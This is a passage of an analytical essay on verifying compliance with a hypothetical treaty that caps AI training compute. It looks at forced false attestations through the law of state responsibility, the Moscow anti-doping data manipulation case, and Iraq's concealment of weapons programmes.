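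The wording of the cap determines what other states must prove. If each party promises only that it will not carry out a run above the cap itself, other states must show that Tern's run is attributable to Marland. If each party promises to make reasonable efforts to stop its companies, other states must show that Marland's efforts were poor. The parties could go further and promise that no such run will take place on their territory. Marland would then be in breach as soon as Tern exceeded the cap, however carefully it had supervised the company.

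The strictest approach has a precedent in Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. Under a similar clause in an AI treaty, Marland would be responsible for the company's breach whether or not it had forced the company to lie. Governments might resist such a clause because an honest government could be in breach after a company deceived it. If they accepted it, a verifier would still want to know whether a government had forced the lie or been deceived, but would no longer need to find out to establish the state's responsibility.

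### Where deliberateness matters

Premise 5 also describes the falsehood as deliberate, but a state's responsibility usually doesn't depend on intent. The International Law Commission explains that unless the obligation includes a mental element, only the act counts, "independently of any intention". Genocide is an exception because the Genocide Convention defines it by the intent to destroy a group. An ordinary training cap has no such element, so Marland could be in breach whether a clerk made an arithmetical mistake or a minister plotted the violation.

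The Articles do give intent a role in serious breaches. Article 40 applies to gross or systematic violations of peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart, such as the bans on aggression, slavery and genocide. A violation is systematic if a state carries it out in an organised and deliberate way, and the Commission also lists the intent to violate a norm among the factors that make a breach serious. Other states must cooperate to end such a breach and must not recognise its results as lawful. Marland's conduct might well be organised and deliberate, but Article 40 would not cover it because a cap on computation is not a peremptory norm. If the parties want heavier consequences for deliberate cheating, they will have to write them into the treaty.

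Another threshold is *material breach*, which can release the other parties from their own obligations. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or "the violation of a provision essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" (quoted in Ifft, *Witness for the Prosecution*). One remedy, well suited to arms control, lets any party other than the offender suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. Marland's rivals could then lawfully resume large training runs.

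The definition does not mention intent. A run at five times the cap probably violates an essential provision, provided that the breach is Marland's. A forced false attestation could qualify separately, since an AI treaty can hardly achieve its purpose if governments corrupt the system for checking compliance. Some authority also supports giving weight to deliberateness. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice described the United Nations' ending of South Africa's mandate to govern the territory as the exercise of a right to terminate in case of "deliberate and persistent violation" that destroys the purpose of the relationship. Forcing four signatures a year for several years would be both deliberate and persistent, while forcing just one would only be deliberate.

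Governments also weigh intent when they decide how to react. Ifft, a retired State Department official, puts unintentional violations in the mildest of three categories, together with missed deadlines, incomplete data and mistakes by companies that did not understand the rules. The middle category is violations that become politically important but have little substance, and the gravest is those that could alter a military balance. He would not ignore the minor ones, but they are so common that a zero-tolerance policy would catch many countries, including the United States. Marland would like other governments to put Tern's run in the mildest category, but a proven order to lie would make that very difficult.

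Nuclear inspections offer some evidence of how this works in practice. The IAEA's inspectors report to its Board of Governors, which decides whether a state has failed to comply and whether to involve the UN Security Council. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that scientists at a state-funded institute had enriched a small amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. The government said it had neither known about the work nor authorised it. The IAEA's director general called the failure to report a matter of serious concern, but the Board did not find South Korea non-compliant. It noted that the quantities were small and that the experiments did not seem to have continued.

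Iran, which had hidden much of its nuclear programme from the IAEA for nearly two decades, fared worse. In September 2005 the Board found that Iran's many failures to meet its obligations amounted to non-compliance. It separately cited the "history of concealment" as one reason it considered that the matter raised questions for the Security Council, and it reported Iran to the Council the following February.

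Premise 5 gives a forced lie roughly this role, but the Iranian and South Korean cases also differed in other important ways. Iran's programme was much larger than the South Korean experiments, and South Korea was an American ally that had disclosed its experiments itself. The Board might have treated the two countries differently even if it had known nothing about their intentions. A referral may also achieve little. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council and the General Assembly in 2003, and Ifft observed afterwards that neither had taken any action.

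The treaty banning all nuclear tests prohibits explosions but not preparations for them, and Ifft concludes that no general legal principle makes the intention to violate an agreement a violation in itself. If an AI treaty banned only training runs above the cap, Marland's ministry could therefore plan such a run in January without violating it. Dahl's attestation covers more, because it also denies that Tern plans such a run. If the ministry's project were still only a plan on 31 March and Dahl knew about it, the attestation would already be false, and Marland could be in breach of a ban on forced attestations before the training began.

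### A duty to report a company's violation

Baker and colleagues suggest a different way to find out whether a government backs a company's violation. A host government should normally notice a breach on its own territory sooner than a foreign verifier would, so the treaty could require the government to report any breach it finds. Reporting the company suggests that the company is to blame. Staying silent suggests that the government was complicit, if the verifier later discovers the breach. They propose the same duty for cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to help decide whether the provider or its customer is at fault.

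A government's failure to report a breach is stronger evidence of complicity when its regulators would probably have caught the breach. Suppose investigators start with even odds that Marland backed Tern's run. An honest Marland would detect and report such a run 70% of the time, and a complicit Marland would report it only 5% of the time. If Marland reports nothing, the probability that it was complicit rises from 50% to 76%. If an honest Marland would detect and report only 20% of such runs, the probability rises to just 54%. A government with weak regulators can therefore plausibly claim incompetence, and one that plans to cheat has a reason to keep its regulators weak.

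A proven order to lie rules out that excuse, however weak the regulators are. But investigators need a witness or a record to prove the order. A missing report is easier to establish, because the verifier can see for itself that none has arrived, but it is much more ambiguous evidence of the state's intent.

The reporting duty also gives an honest government a way to show good faith that attestations do not. If Marland discovers in February that Tern has broken the cap, it can report the company and stop the run. If the ministry fails to report, that is an omission by a state organ, so the other parties do not need Article 8 to attribute it to the state.

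A complicit government could try to abuse the duty by turning in its accomplice. Marland could order the run, wait until it had the finished model, and then falsely report that Tern had acted alone. This would be risky if Dahl had signed a forced attestation in the meantime, because Dahl would face punishment at home anyway and would have a strong reason to describe the official's visit.

In another respect, the two mechanisms work against each other. Marland could answer a charge of failing to report by producing Dahl's signed statement and saying it had no reason to doubt a responsible officer. This excuse is especially strong if Dahl signed in good faith. An attestation rule could therefore make a guilty government's silence look more innocent.

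The drafters could prevent this by stating in the treaty that an attestation never relieves the government of its own duty to check and report. They could also require a named official to make separate enquiries and then countersign each attestation. The countersignature would be an act of the state under Article 4, so there would be no need to prove an order. The International Law Commission treats the state as a single legal person. If the treaty required the statement to be accurate, Marland therefore could not avoid responsibility by showing that one ministry had hidden the run from another. It could still use that fact to argue that the official who signed had not lied.

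## The Moscow anti-doping laboratory data, 2018 to 2020

A state may falsify evidence that a verifier demands about an old violation, and the falsification can be easier to prove than the violation itself. The closest real test of this idea comes from sport. In 2018 Russia promised the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) an authentic copy of a Moscow laboratory's test results, and somebody altered the results before WADA could copy them. The fullest account is the Court of Arbitration for Sport's award in *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020).

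### The doping scheme and the leaked database

Grigory Rodchenkov ran the Moscow laboratory until November 2015. In May 2016 American news outlets published his allegation that the Russian state had sponsored a doping programme, and WADA appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate. McLaren reported in July that the Ministry of Sport had directed the scheme with help from the FSB, Russia's security service. When a Russian athlete's sample looked positive on the first screening, the deputy sports minister could order the laboratory to "save" the athlete. The laboratory then stopped testing the sample, reported it to WADA as negative and falsified the result in its own database.

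McLaren asked for the laboratory's server data but could not get it. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the database covering samples from January 2012 to August 2015. It contained suspicious screening results that the laboratory had never reported or followed up, as expected from McLaren's account. WADA then wanted the original data and the stored urine samples to identify the real positives and clear the other athletes.

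### A promise of authentic data

Russian officials at first said that handing over the samples would break Russian law because they were potential evidence. The Investigative Committee, a federal police agency under the president's direct control, had opened a criminal investigation and sealed the laboratory's stores. WADA in turn refused to reinstate RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency, which it had declared non-compliant in 2015.

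In a letter of 13 September 2018, the sports minister, Pavel Kolobkov, promised WADA access to an authentic copy of the database once WADA reinstated RUSADA and the Investigative Committee agreed. WADA reinstated RUSADA a week later, on condition that RUSADA and the ministry procure the authentic data by 31 December. The arbitrators later read the letter as accepting that the doping scheme had existed, though The Sports Integrity Initiative (2021) questions whether Russia ever accepted this.

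WADA's first team arrived in Moscow on 17 December but could not agree on terms of access and left without the data. A second team worked in the laboratory from 10 to 17 January 2019 and copied more than 23 terabytes.

Although Kolobkov's letter was a promise and Dahl's attestation describes past events, both establish in advance what the verifier should receive. This later helped WADA, because the arbitrators thought that after so much correspondence about preserving the data, nobody acting innocently would have made large changes to it without recording them and telling WADA at once.

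### The changes and how experts dated them

RUSADA's lawyers conceded that the laboratory's system administrator, Evgeny Mochalov, had done what WADA's experts said he had done on the computers, but denied that any of it was improper. The main actions were:

- **17 December 2018:** he set the database server's clock back to November 2015, altered files, deleted at least 450 backups and overwrote free disk space with zeros. He then deleted the log entries for these commands.
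- **1 to 9 January 2019:** he deleted almost 20,000 files and folders.
- **8 January:** he set the clock back to May 2015 and replaced the database with an earlier version, which made that version seem to have been there since May 2015.
- **16 January, while WADA's team was copying:** he set a second server's clock back to August 2015, reformatted one of its disks and overwrote free space on another.

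Rodchenkov was still the laboratory's director in May and August 2015, so changes with those dates would look like his work.

The experts, who included two from the University of Lausanne, could still reconstruct much of this. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's reference to it, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. The experts recovered deleted scripts containing the back-dating commands, along with parts of deleted databases. Mochalov also confused the day with the month when he tried to return the clock to 8 January 2019, and set it ahead to 1 August.

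The recovered files included database backups from 6 and 9 January. WADA pointed out that the 6 January backup matched the whistleblower's copy and the 9 January backup matched the data its team received, so the incriminating results must have disappeared in those three days. A female track and field athlete's ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, which can indicate steroid use, had dropped from above 4:1 to 2.3:1. A skater's positive result for furosemide, a banned diuretic, and the confirmation of a curler's suspicious testosterone ratio had disappeared.

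### The planted messages

The database also stored messages between laboratory staff. In August 2019 Kolobkov wrote to WADA that Russian experts had found messages between Rodchenkov and his deputy, Timofey Sobolevsky, about taking money from athletes. He said the messages showed that the two men had threatened to falsify athletes' results unless paid.

WADA's experts compared the messages with the whistleblower's copy. Ten messages appeared only in the Moscow data, three had different contents there, and 25 were missing from it. The missing ones implicated Evgeny Kudryavtsev, the head of sample reception, who was by then testifying against Rodchenkov in other cases. One of the altered messages was originally just "OK," sent by Kudryavtsev to Sobolevsky. In the new version, Rodchenkov told Sobolevsky to process some files under "the scheme" and take home a bonus.

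The experts could show without the whistleblower's copy that the three messages had been altered. The messages' identification numbers were out of chronological order, and deleted logs on the laboratory's disk still held the original versions. When a replacement was too long to fit in the original's space, the database had split it between two locations, which had not happened to any other message. The experts used the order in which the system had written the entries to date the changes to between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019.

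The arbitrators concluded that someone had made these changes to frame Rodchenkov and Sobolevsky and protect Kudryavtsev. In a legal note on the case, WADA (2021) explains that the messages supported Russia's claim that there had been a private extortion scheme rather than a centralised doping programme.

Marland's government makes the same kind of claim when it says that Tern acted alone. Blaming Rodchenkov could in principle explain false results from 2012 to 2015, when he ran the laboratory. The later changes, made in an attempt to blame him for that scheme, were a new offence. They were much harder to blame on him because they were made three years after he resigned, in a laboratory that the Investigative Committee controlled.

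The Sports Integrity Initiative reports that in December 2019 the Investigative Committee accused Rodchenkov of manipulating the database remotely. But the last recorded remote access was in June 2016, and RUSADA never suggested to the arbitrators that an unauthorised person had entered the laboratory during the weeks in question.

WADA's questions also led to a second set of false evidence. In October 2019 the ministry sent another hard drive, which supposedly supported the Russian experts' explanations. WADA's experts found that someone had altered its contents only days earlier and that it held fabricated backups containing the planted messages. RUSADA did not rely on this drive in its defence.

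### The Russian explanations

RUSADA's strongest objection was that the whistleblower's copy might itself be a forgery. WADA had not documented who had held the copy, and it withheld some of the original files to protect its source. Paul Wang, RUSADA's computer expert, therefore argued that WADA's whole analysis rested on the unproven assumption that the copy was authentic.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport answered that the recovered files proved enough of the alterations without the copy. The files also supported the copy's authenticity, because old messages in the copy matched deleted records on the laboratory's disk. WADA's lawyer asked Wang how the messages could match if they had never been genuine. Wang suggested that the whistleblower might have planted them there, but nobody in the case had argued this, and he eventually said he had no explanation.

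RUSADA also argued that Mochalov had only been maintaining an unstable system, and that no relevant test results had changed.

| Action | Russian explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting at least 450 backups | The disk needed more space | About 93% of the disk was already free |
| Setting the clock back to 2015 | A former administrator had recommended this when the system was unstable | A technical report that RUSADA itself submitted found no sign of instability |
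| Deleting almost 20,000 files in January | Routine maintenance | The experts found no similar deletions in earlier Januaries, and 79% of the files dated from 2008 to 2017 |
| Deleting the command logs | To avoid confusion and accidental repetition | Nobody told WADA about the commands until its experts had found traces of them |

Mochalov gave these explanations in a written statement, except the one about disk space, which came from the Russian forensic experts. The day before the hearing in November 2020, the arbitrators learned that he had severe pneumonia and could not testify, so he was never questioned about them. RUSADA produced no medical evidence, and the arbitrators gave his statement very little weight. They also discounted the Russian experts' account of why he had acted, because it largely repeated what he had told the experts.

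TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported after the award that the Russian authorities still rejected the accusation of manipulation. RUSADA (2021) called the findings flawed and one-sided but decided not to challenge the award.

### What the arbitrators found about who was responsible

WADA's rules required it to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that its version was more likely than not. RUSADA wanted the stricter standard of Swiss law, under which the arbitrators had to be convinced on objective grounds. The arbitrators found, on both standards, that the data were not authentic and that the purpose of the changes was to reduce or avoid the consequences of the doping scheme.

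They were less definite about who was behind the changes. In one passage they described the changes as made "apparently by or at the request of the Russian authorities," but in others they stated without qualification that the Russian authorities manipulated the data. WADA also blames the Russian authorities without qualification in its own account of the decision.

The case against the authorities was circumstantial but strong. The laboratory was supposedly a crime scene under the Investigative Committee's supervision, and the changes helped the officials whom McLaren had implicated. But WADA told the arbitrators that it could not identify the individuals responsible, and the award names no official who gave Mochalov an order. In Marland, the equivalent would be proving that somebody had falsified Tern's records in a police-guarded building without identifying the official who visited Dahl.

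RUSADA was liable whoever had changed the data, so the arbitrators did not have to decide whether Mochalov, a laboratory employee, was acting for the state. A court applying the law of state responsibility would have had to decide that question.

### Why RUSADA was liable for other people's conduct

WADA did not accuse RUSADA of altering the laboratory's data, and it knew when it set the condition that RUSADA had no independent access to them. But RUSADA had to "procure" the data, which meant getting whoever controlled them to deliver an authentic copy. Under WADA's compliance rules, government interference also does not excuse a failure to meet an obligation.

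The arbitrators agreed with WADA that the system would be "toothless" without the rule, because an unscrupulous government could sabotage its own anti-doping agency and face no consequences. The rule works like a promise by Marland that no oversized run will take place on its territory.

Such a rule can make the wrong party responsible for repairing the damage. The award required RUSADA to investigate the cases affected by the alterations and do everything possible to find the authentic data. Inside the Games reported that RUSADA then insisted it had no jurisdiction over the laboratory's data.

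RUSADA's director, Yuriy Ganus, had been unusually open about the problem. In September 2019 he wrote that the rules required a declaration of non-compliance, and that the people responsible for ending the doping crisis had betrayed his agency. Play the Game (2020) reports that Ganus was fired in August 2020 over allegations against him. His openness gives little support to premise 3, because nothing suggests that an order to lie prompted him to speak out.

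As a condition of reinstatement, WADA wanted RUSADA's director to confirm every quarter that the Russian authorities had respected the agency's independence and had not tried to interfere. This was close to a personal attestation. A state that interfered would then have had to make the director lie, let the director report the interference, or explain why a report was missing.

### Why the sanctions lasted two years

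WADA asked for four years of sanctions. The arbitrators held that WADA's rules allowed this and that the manipulation "could hardly be more serious," but imposed two years from 17 December 2020. The standard ban on a country's representatives sitting on sports boards was one year or until reinstatement, whichever was longer. The standard exclusion from the Olympics covered the next Games or lasted until reinstatement. WADA had also confirmed that it meant the four years to cover only one summer and one winter Olympics. Because the Tokyo Games had moved to 2021, two years were enough to cover both Tokyo and the 2022 Beijing winter Games.

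The arbitrators also considered the sanctions' combined effect and the people they would hurt. They thought severe measures against a new generation of Russian athletes might go further than necessary. Although government interference could not excuse RUSADA's breach, they believed they could consider it when choosing the consequences.

During the two years, Russia could not host the Olympics, the Paralympics or any world championships, or bid for future ones. The award also restricted the use of the Russian flag and, with some exceptions, barred senior officials from these events. RUSADA was fined 10% of its 2019 income or $100,000, whichever was lower.

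WADA had wanted to bar Russian athletes from competing unless they could prove that the manipulation did not implicate them. The arbitrators rejected this because athletes might have had to search through 23 terabytes of data, and because WADA had held the leaked copy for three years and could have pursued suspected dopers itself. Athletes who were not already suspended could therefore compete as neutrals. The arbitrators warned that the lighter sanctions did not validate Russia's conduct, according to doping.nl's summary of the award, *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*.

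### What a treaty verifier might lack

WADA had an independent copy of the records before it asked for them. The arbitrators used the copy to establish the ten invented messages and the 25 deletions, though they did not need it to find a breach. WADA also used it to work out what to look for. The recovered files might not have been enough if the administrator had overwritten the disks more thoroughly. Even with both sources, the arbitrators concluded that nobody would ever know how many cheats had escaped detection.

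A verifier in Marland might have neither a leaked copy nor access to the disks. A deposited hash of Tern's computing logs would let the verifier detect a change but not recover missing data. A sealed copy of the logs would allow both.

The Moscow case also involved falsified data rather than a forced personal signature. When WADA copied the data, nobody had to attest personally that they were complete. If WADA had required signatures from Mochalov, the laboratory's acting director and the Investigative Committee's officer in charge of the site, it would have had two more people to question about who knew of the changes.

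But Mochalov's later statement is a reason to doubt that signatures alone would have revealed much. He was a named insider, and the arbitrators rejected his written account, yet nobody established who, if anyone, had instructed him. A treaty could improve on this by requiring signers to answer questions in person and counting an unexplained absence as a missing attestation.

The threat of sanctions also failed to prevent the manipulation. In December 2017 the International Olympic Committee suspended Russia's Olympic committee and fined it $15 million over the doping scheme. In September 2018 WADA warned RUSADA and the ministry that providing authentic data was a critical requirement, the category with the heaviest penalties. Honest disclosure would have exposed Russian athletes, and the manipulation might have gone undetected. WADA's compliance committee thought the back-dating had almost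 worked, so whoever ordered it may have judged the risk worth taking.

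## What a false statement proves about intent, and the case of Iraq

Premise 5 makes a legal claim and also the factual claim that an order to lie shows the falsehood was deliberate. If investigators find Tern's run, Dahl's signed statement and a genuine message in which the ministry tells Dahl to sign, they can prove a good deal about what Marland intended, but probably less than its rivals will claim.

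### Four meanings of "intent"

A government that accuses Marland of acting intentionally could mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means in Marland | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An official knew that Dahl's statement was false | A progress report on the run, addressed to that official |
| Concealment | The ministry wanted the verifier to believe the statement | The order to sign |
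| Direction | The ministry ordered the run | Budgets, contracts, instructions to Tern's engineers |
| Planned use | The ministry had a purpose for the model, such as cyberattacks | Plans for deploying it |

Some of these can be true without the others. An official might know about the run and do nothing. The ministry might hide a run that Tern had started on its own. It might also order a run because it feared a rival was doing the same, and have no plan for the finished model.

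Premise 5 requires only knowledge and concealment, but Marland's rivals will probably care most about planned use. An order to lie reveals very little about that.

Even if the ministry was hiding something, it might not be what investigators suspect. Suppose the unregistered building also housed a lawful codebreaking project. An official who had never heard of the run might send Dahl the same message, pressing for a prompt signature, only to keep inspectors away from the codebreakers.

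### When English courts let a lie support guilt

Criminal courts often have to decide what a proven lie shows about the person who told it. In R v Lucas, a 1981 case about smuggled cannabis, the English Court of Appeal held that a lie told outside court can support other evidence of guilt only under four conditions:

1. The lie was deliberate.
2. It concerned a material issue.
3. Its motive was "a realisation of guilt and a fear of the truth."
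4. Independent evidence, and not just the witness whose story the lie is meant to support, shows that it was a lie.

The judges wanted juries to remember that people also lie to bolster a just cause, out of shame, or to hide disgraceful behaviour from their families.

The statement Dahl was compelled to make clearly concerns a material issue, since the treaty's drafters chose the sentence for its importance. The falsehood is deliberate on Marland's part if whoever sent the order knew about the run.

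Motive is the difficult condition to establish, because ministries with different motives might send Dahl the same message. A ministry that ordered the run has reason to fear the truth, but so does one that is ashamed of having supervised Tern badly. A third might believe that a hostile neighbour would use any inspection to spy.

The requirement of independent evidence guards against circular reasoning. Investigators may not use Dahl's lie to prove that Tern broke the cap and then use the breach to prove that Dahl lied. To prove the breach, they need the chips, the electricity bills or the model itself.

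### What American courts infer from a signature

Courts have ruled on the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications that inspired the attestation rule. Shareholders who sue for fraud must set out facts that strongly suggest *scienter*, meaning that the executives knew the accounts were wrong or were severely reckless about them. Some argued that a signed certification of false accounts was such a fact.

Federal appeals courts have mostly refused to infer fraud from a signature on a false certification alone. In Garfield v. NDC Health (2006), the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that if the signature were enough, every company that made an accounting error would face an inference of fraud. The certification supports that inference only if the signer had reason to know or suspect that the accounts were wrong, because of glaring irregularities or other "red flags." In Zucco v. Digimarc (2009), which involved a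 technology company that had restated its earnings, the Ninth Circuit held that required certifications "add nothing substantial to the scienter calculus."

Both courts were deciding whether a lawsuit could go ahead, and neither was considering a government. But their reasoning applies to Dahl. Anyone in Dahl's post has to sign every quarter, so investigators can't tell from the signature alone whether Dahl was honest, deceived or lying.

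Garfield gives another reason to impose a duty to inquire. If Dahl's search turned up red flags, signing without asking about them would be evidence of recklessness at least. But it would be evidence against Dahl, and investigators would still need to connect Dahl's state of mind to the ministry's.

### How international judges infer what a state knew

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice allowed this kind of connection to rest on indirect evidence. Britain could not search Albania's files for proof that Albania knew about the mines in its waters. The Court held that a state's control over its own territory often prevents its victims from obtaining direct proof, so they should have more freedom to rely on inference. It gave special weight to linked facts that lead logically to a single conclusion.

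But the Court refused to infer that Albania knew about the mines merely because it controlled the territory. Albania had been watching the strait closely, and naval experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court found that these two facts together left no reasonable doubt that Albania knew.

Britain had also alleged that Yugoslavia laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness was a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen mines loaded onto two ships. The judges found this evidence too weak to support such a serious charge against a state. Indirect evidence in the same case therefore proved that Albania knew about the mines, but not who had laid them. Investigators in Marland could easily end up in the same position.

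In the Bosnian Genocide case, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. It also held that a pattern of conduct would prove genocidal intent only if it could point to nothing else. Breaking a cap on computation is a much less serious charge than genocide, so a court might accept weaker evidence. Still, Marland's lawyers would argue that a cover-up explains the message to Dahl just as well as a secret state project does.

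### How far an order to lie shifts the odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong that defence is. Investigators have found Tern's run but don't yet know the government's role. They think there is a 30% chance that the ministry directed the run, a 20% chance that Tern acted alone and the ministry covered it up, and a 50% chance that the government knew nothing.

They then find an authentic order telling Dahl to lie. Suppose they had a 20% chance of finding such an order if the ministry directed the run and the same chance if it only covered the run up. If the government was ignorant, there was no order to find. To update each probability, they multiply it by the chance of finding the order under that explanation, then divide by the total:

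- Directed: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, which is 60% of the total
- Cover-up: 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, which is 40% of the total
- Ignorance: 0.50 × 0 = 0

The order rules out Marland's claim that Tern deceived the government. It doesn't help show whether the ministry directed the run or only covered it up, because the odds between those two remain 3 to 2 after the discovery. The probability that the ministry directed the run has doubled only because the order rules out ignorance.

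An order might even make a cover-up more likely. A ministry that plans a run in January has months to arrange for Dahl to know nothing, but one that discovers Tern's breach in the last week of March has to act quickly and may find that Dahl already knows. If an order is twice as likely in a cover-up as in a directed run, the chances become 43% that the ministry directed the run and 57% that it covered it up.

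To tell the two apart, investigators need evidence about the start of the run. Suppose they discover that the ministry paid for electricity at the unregistered building in January. If they had a 50% chance of finding such a payment when the ministry directed the run and a 5% chance when it did not, the probability that the ministry directed it rises from the original 60% to 94%.

| Explanation | Before the order | After the order | After the January payment as well |
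|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry directed the run | 30% | 60% | 94% |
| Tern acted alone and the ministry covered it up | 20% | 40% | 6% |
| The government knew nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The probability that the government was ignorant is zero only if the order is authentic. If there were a 2% chance that investigators would receive a convincing forgery when the government was innocent, the probability of ignorance would be 9%. A 9% chance of ignorance could matter a great deal if the proposed response were an attack on a data centre.

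All of these figures apply only when investigators have already found a run. In Iraq's case, other governments tried to infer from proven lies that the country had weapons nobody had found.

### Iraq's false declarations

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had to declare what it had. The IAEA checked the nuclear declarations, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the rest.

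Iraq's declarations were false from the start. According to UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999), a high-level committee that included Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, decided in 1991 to hand over only some of the weapons. It wanted to surrender the older ones, keep the ability to make more, and hide the biological programme entirely. UNSCOM says it deduced this policy partly from the false declarations themselves. By the time of its report, Iraq had also supported that deduction by acknowledging that it decided in 1991 to limit its disclosures.

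Iraq then made its position much worse by secretly destroying large numbers of undeclared weapons in the summer of 1991, after inspectors photographed hidden nuclear equipment. It admitted this only in March 1992 and said it had kept no records. After the destruction, many of the weapons Iraq was lying about no longer existed, and it had lost the best means of proving that they were gone.

The motives for some of the lies remain unclear. For six years Iraq insisted that it had destroyed its banned missile launchers in July 1991. UNSCOM checked this claim against aerial images from the time and found that the launchers had not been destroyed then. Iraq changed the date to October and gave no credible reason for the false date. This lie was deliberate and material, but it would fail the motive requirement of the English test. Iraq might have been hiding launchers, or protecting whoever had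 kept them for three extra months.

The inspectors were too trusting at first. UNSCOM built its missile monitoring system on the assumption that Iraq's government would obey the ban, so any discrepancies would be honest mistakes by individuals. According to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, UNSCOM reported in June 1995 that the remaining uncertainties about missiles and chemical weapons did not look like an effort to hide a banned programme. On 1 July Iraq admitted making biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons.

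Iraq's leaders had been following the biological question closely. The Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995) records a discussion in February 1995 of how UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, might interpret the biological file, so the subject had reached Saddam himself while his government was still hiding the programme. Saddam seldom put decisions about weapons in writing, which makes a record of him talking about them unusually useful.

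### The documents on the chicken farm

Husayn Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had been in charge of Iraq's weapons industries. When he fled to Jordan in August 1995, the Iraqi government had to guess what he would reveal.

The Iraq Survey Group later reconstructed what happened next. The security services had been hiding the weapons programmes' technical documents in a Baghdad safe house. Saddam's son Qusay questioned the colonel responsible for them, who soon received orders to take the papers out of the city and burn them. The colonel had burned about a quarter when someone thought of using the rest to incriminate Kamil. A convoy carried them by night to Kamil's chicken farm.

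Ekeus was about to leave Baghdad when Saddam's secretary arranged for him to hear that the government had found some documents. At the farm where they were kept, inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as though somebody had thrown dirt over them to make them look old. UNSCOM later found other reasons to doubt the story that Kamil had hidden the documents there. The farm's manager said that security officers had seized the place about ten days before the inspectors gained access, and aerial images showed that several shipping containers had left shortly before the visit. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* says only that Kamil had "ostensibly" hidden the documents at the farm.

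The papers themselves were valuable. A United Nations report later that year said Iraq's new disclosures had greatly sped up the inspectors' work. Iraq withdrew its biological declaration and admitted it had put biological agents into weapons.

The false part was the story about who had hidden the papers. Iraq was trying to blame one man for the state's deception, as Marland does when it blames Tern. Kamil was in Jordan when the convoy drove to the farm, so he could not have sent it. Whoever did could command the security services' trucks and had the help of the president's secretary. The staging was therefore stronger evidence of the state's involvement than the documents would have been if Iraq had just handed them over.

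The accusation was still partly true. Kamil had ordered the original collection of the documents in 1991, and he and Qusay directed the concealment until Kamil left. A government looking for someone to blame will often choose a person who is guilty of something, so investigators who discover that the evidence was planted should not conclude that the person is innocent.

UNSCOM then asked who could have organised such a large deception. It reasoned that hiding production equipment needed the military industries, buying parts abroad needed the intelligence service, and moving the material needed reliable drivers. Images from 1991 showed vehicles of the Special Republican Guard, Saddam's elite protection force, moving nuclear equipment. By 1999 several sources had told UNSCOM that a small committee chaired by Saddam's secretary made the most important decisions about concealment.

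This is close to the linked evidence that the International Court of Justice accepted in the Corfu Channel case. The Iraq Survey Group's interviews and captured documents largely confirmed it for the years up to 1995. UNSCOM had weaker support for its suggestion that Iraq might still be hiding weapons. It had good evidence that officials were hiding papers and moving vehicles during inspections, but much less evidence of what they were protecting.

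UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records that Ekeus and two colleagues interviewed Kamil in Amman on 22 August 1995 for about three hours. Kamil told them that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the inspections began, and that he had personally ordered the destruction of its chemical weapons. His defection made Iraq harder to believe because it exposed the earlier lies, even though he himself said the weapons were gone.

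### Pledges signed under threat of death

Iraq also made its scientists and officials sign personal statements about banned weapons. These pledges are the closest historical parallel to Dahl's attestation, though most were promises to the Iraqi government and no treaty required them. The Iraq Survey Group learned about them mainly from interviews after the invasion.

| Date | Who signed | What they signed | Stated penalty |
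|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, 1994–95 and 1999 | An employee of the Military Industrialization Commission, which ran Iraq's weapons industries | That he understood his orders to obey the UN restrictions | Death, at least in 1993 |
| After Kamil's flight in August 1995 | About 500 scientists and nuclear officials | That they would hide no equipment or documents | None reported |
| 1996 | Weapons scientists | That they would hand over any weapons documents in their homes | Possible execution |
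| 1997 | The Commission's employees | That they had no banned documents or equipment | Death |
| 1999 | The Commission's employees | That they would not import restricted materials or withhold documents | None reported |

Iraqi scientists signed statements under threat of death, but the threat mostly discouraged lying, because the penalty was for breaking the rules. After the 1997 order, scientists gave up whole rooms full of documents. Here the state wanted something from its employees and could punish them for refusing, so personal attestations worked much as they do under Sarbanes-Oxley. A verifier who heard only about the threat might wrongly assume that the state was forcing the scientists to lie.

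The government's intent is harder to establish. The Commission passed the documents to the National Monitoring Directorate, Iraq's official link with the inspectors, and the minister who had ordered the statements did not know what became of them. A year later Saddam told the directorate to set up a committee to purge the military industries of records about past programmes. The committee destroyed duplicates of declared papers and continued to hide others that might cause trouble. The pledges may therefore have helped the state gather evidence it did not want the inspectors to see.

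The Iraq Survey Group considered several purposes for the forms. They gave Iraq something to show the UN. They may also have stopped scientists from doing banned research on their own, or kept any authorised research under tight control so that nobody revealed it by accident. A signed form is consistent with all of these. Some scientists may also have had documents at home on the state's orders. Kamil had said in 1991 that he would order them to hide evidence of the biological programme in their houses, and five years later they could be killed for keeping such papers.

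In January 2003, just before the war, the head of the monitoring directorate also told Republican Guard commanders to sign statements that their units had no banned weapons, and warned that they would be held responsible for anything the inspectors found. The commanders set up committees to check. As far as the Iraq Survey Group could establish, their statements were true. Pressure to sign is therefore poor evidence that a statement is false, so investigators have to establish the falsehood separately.

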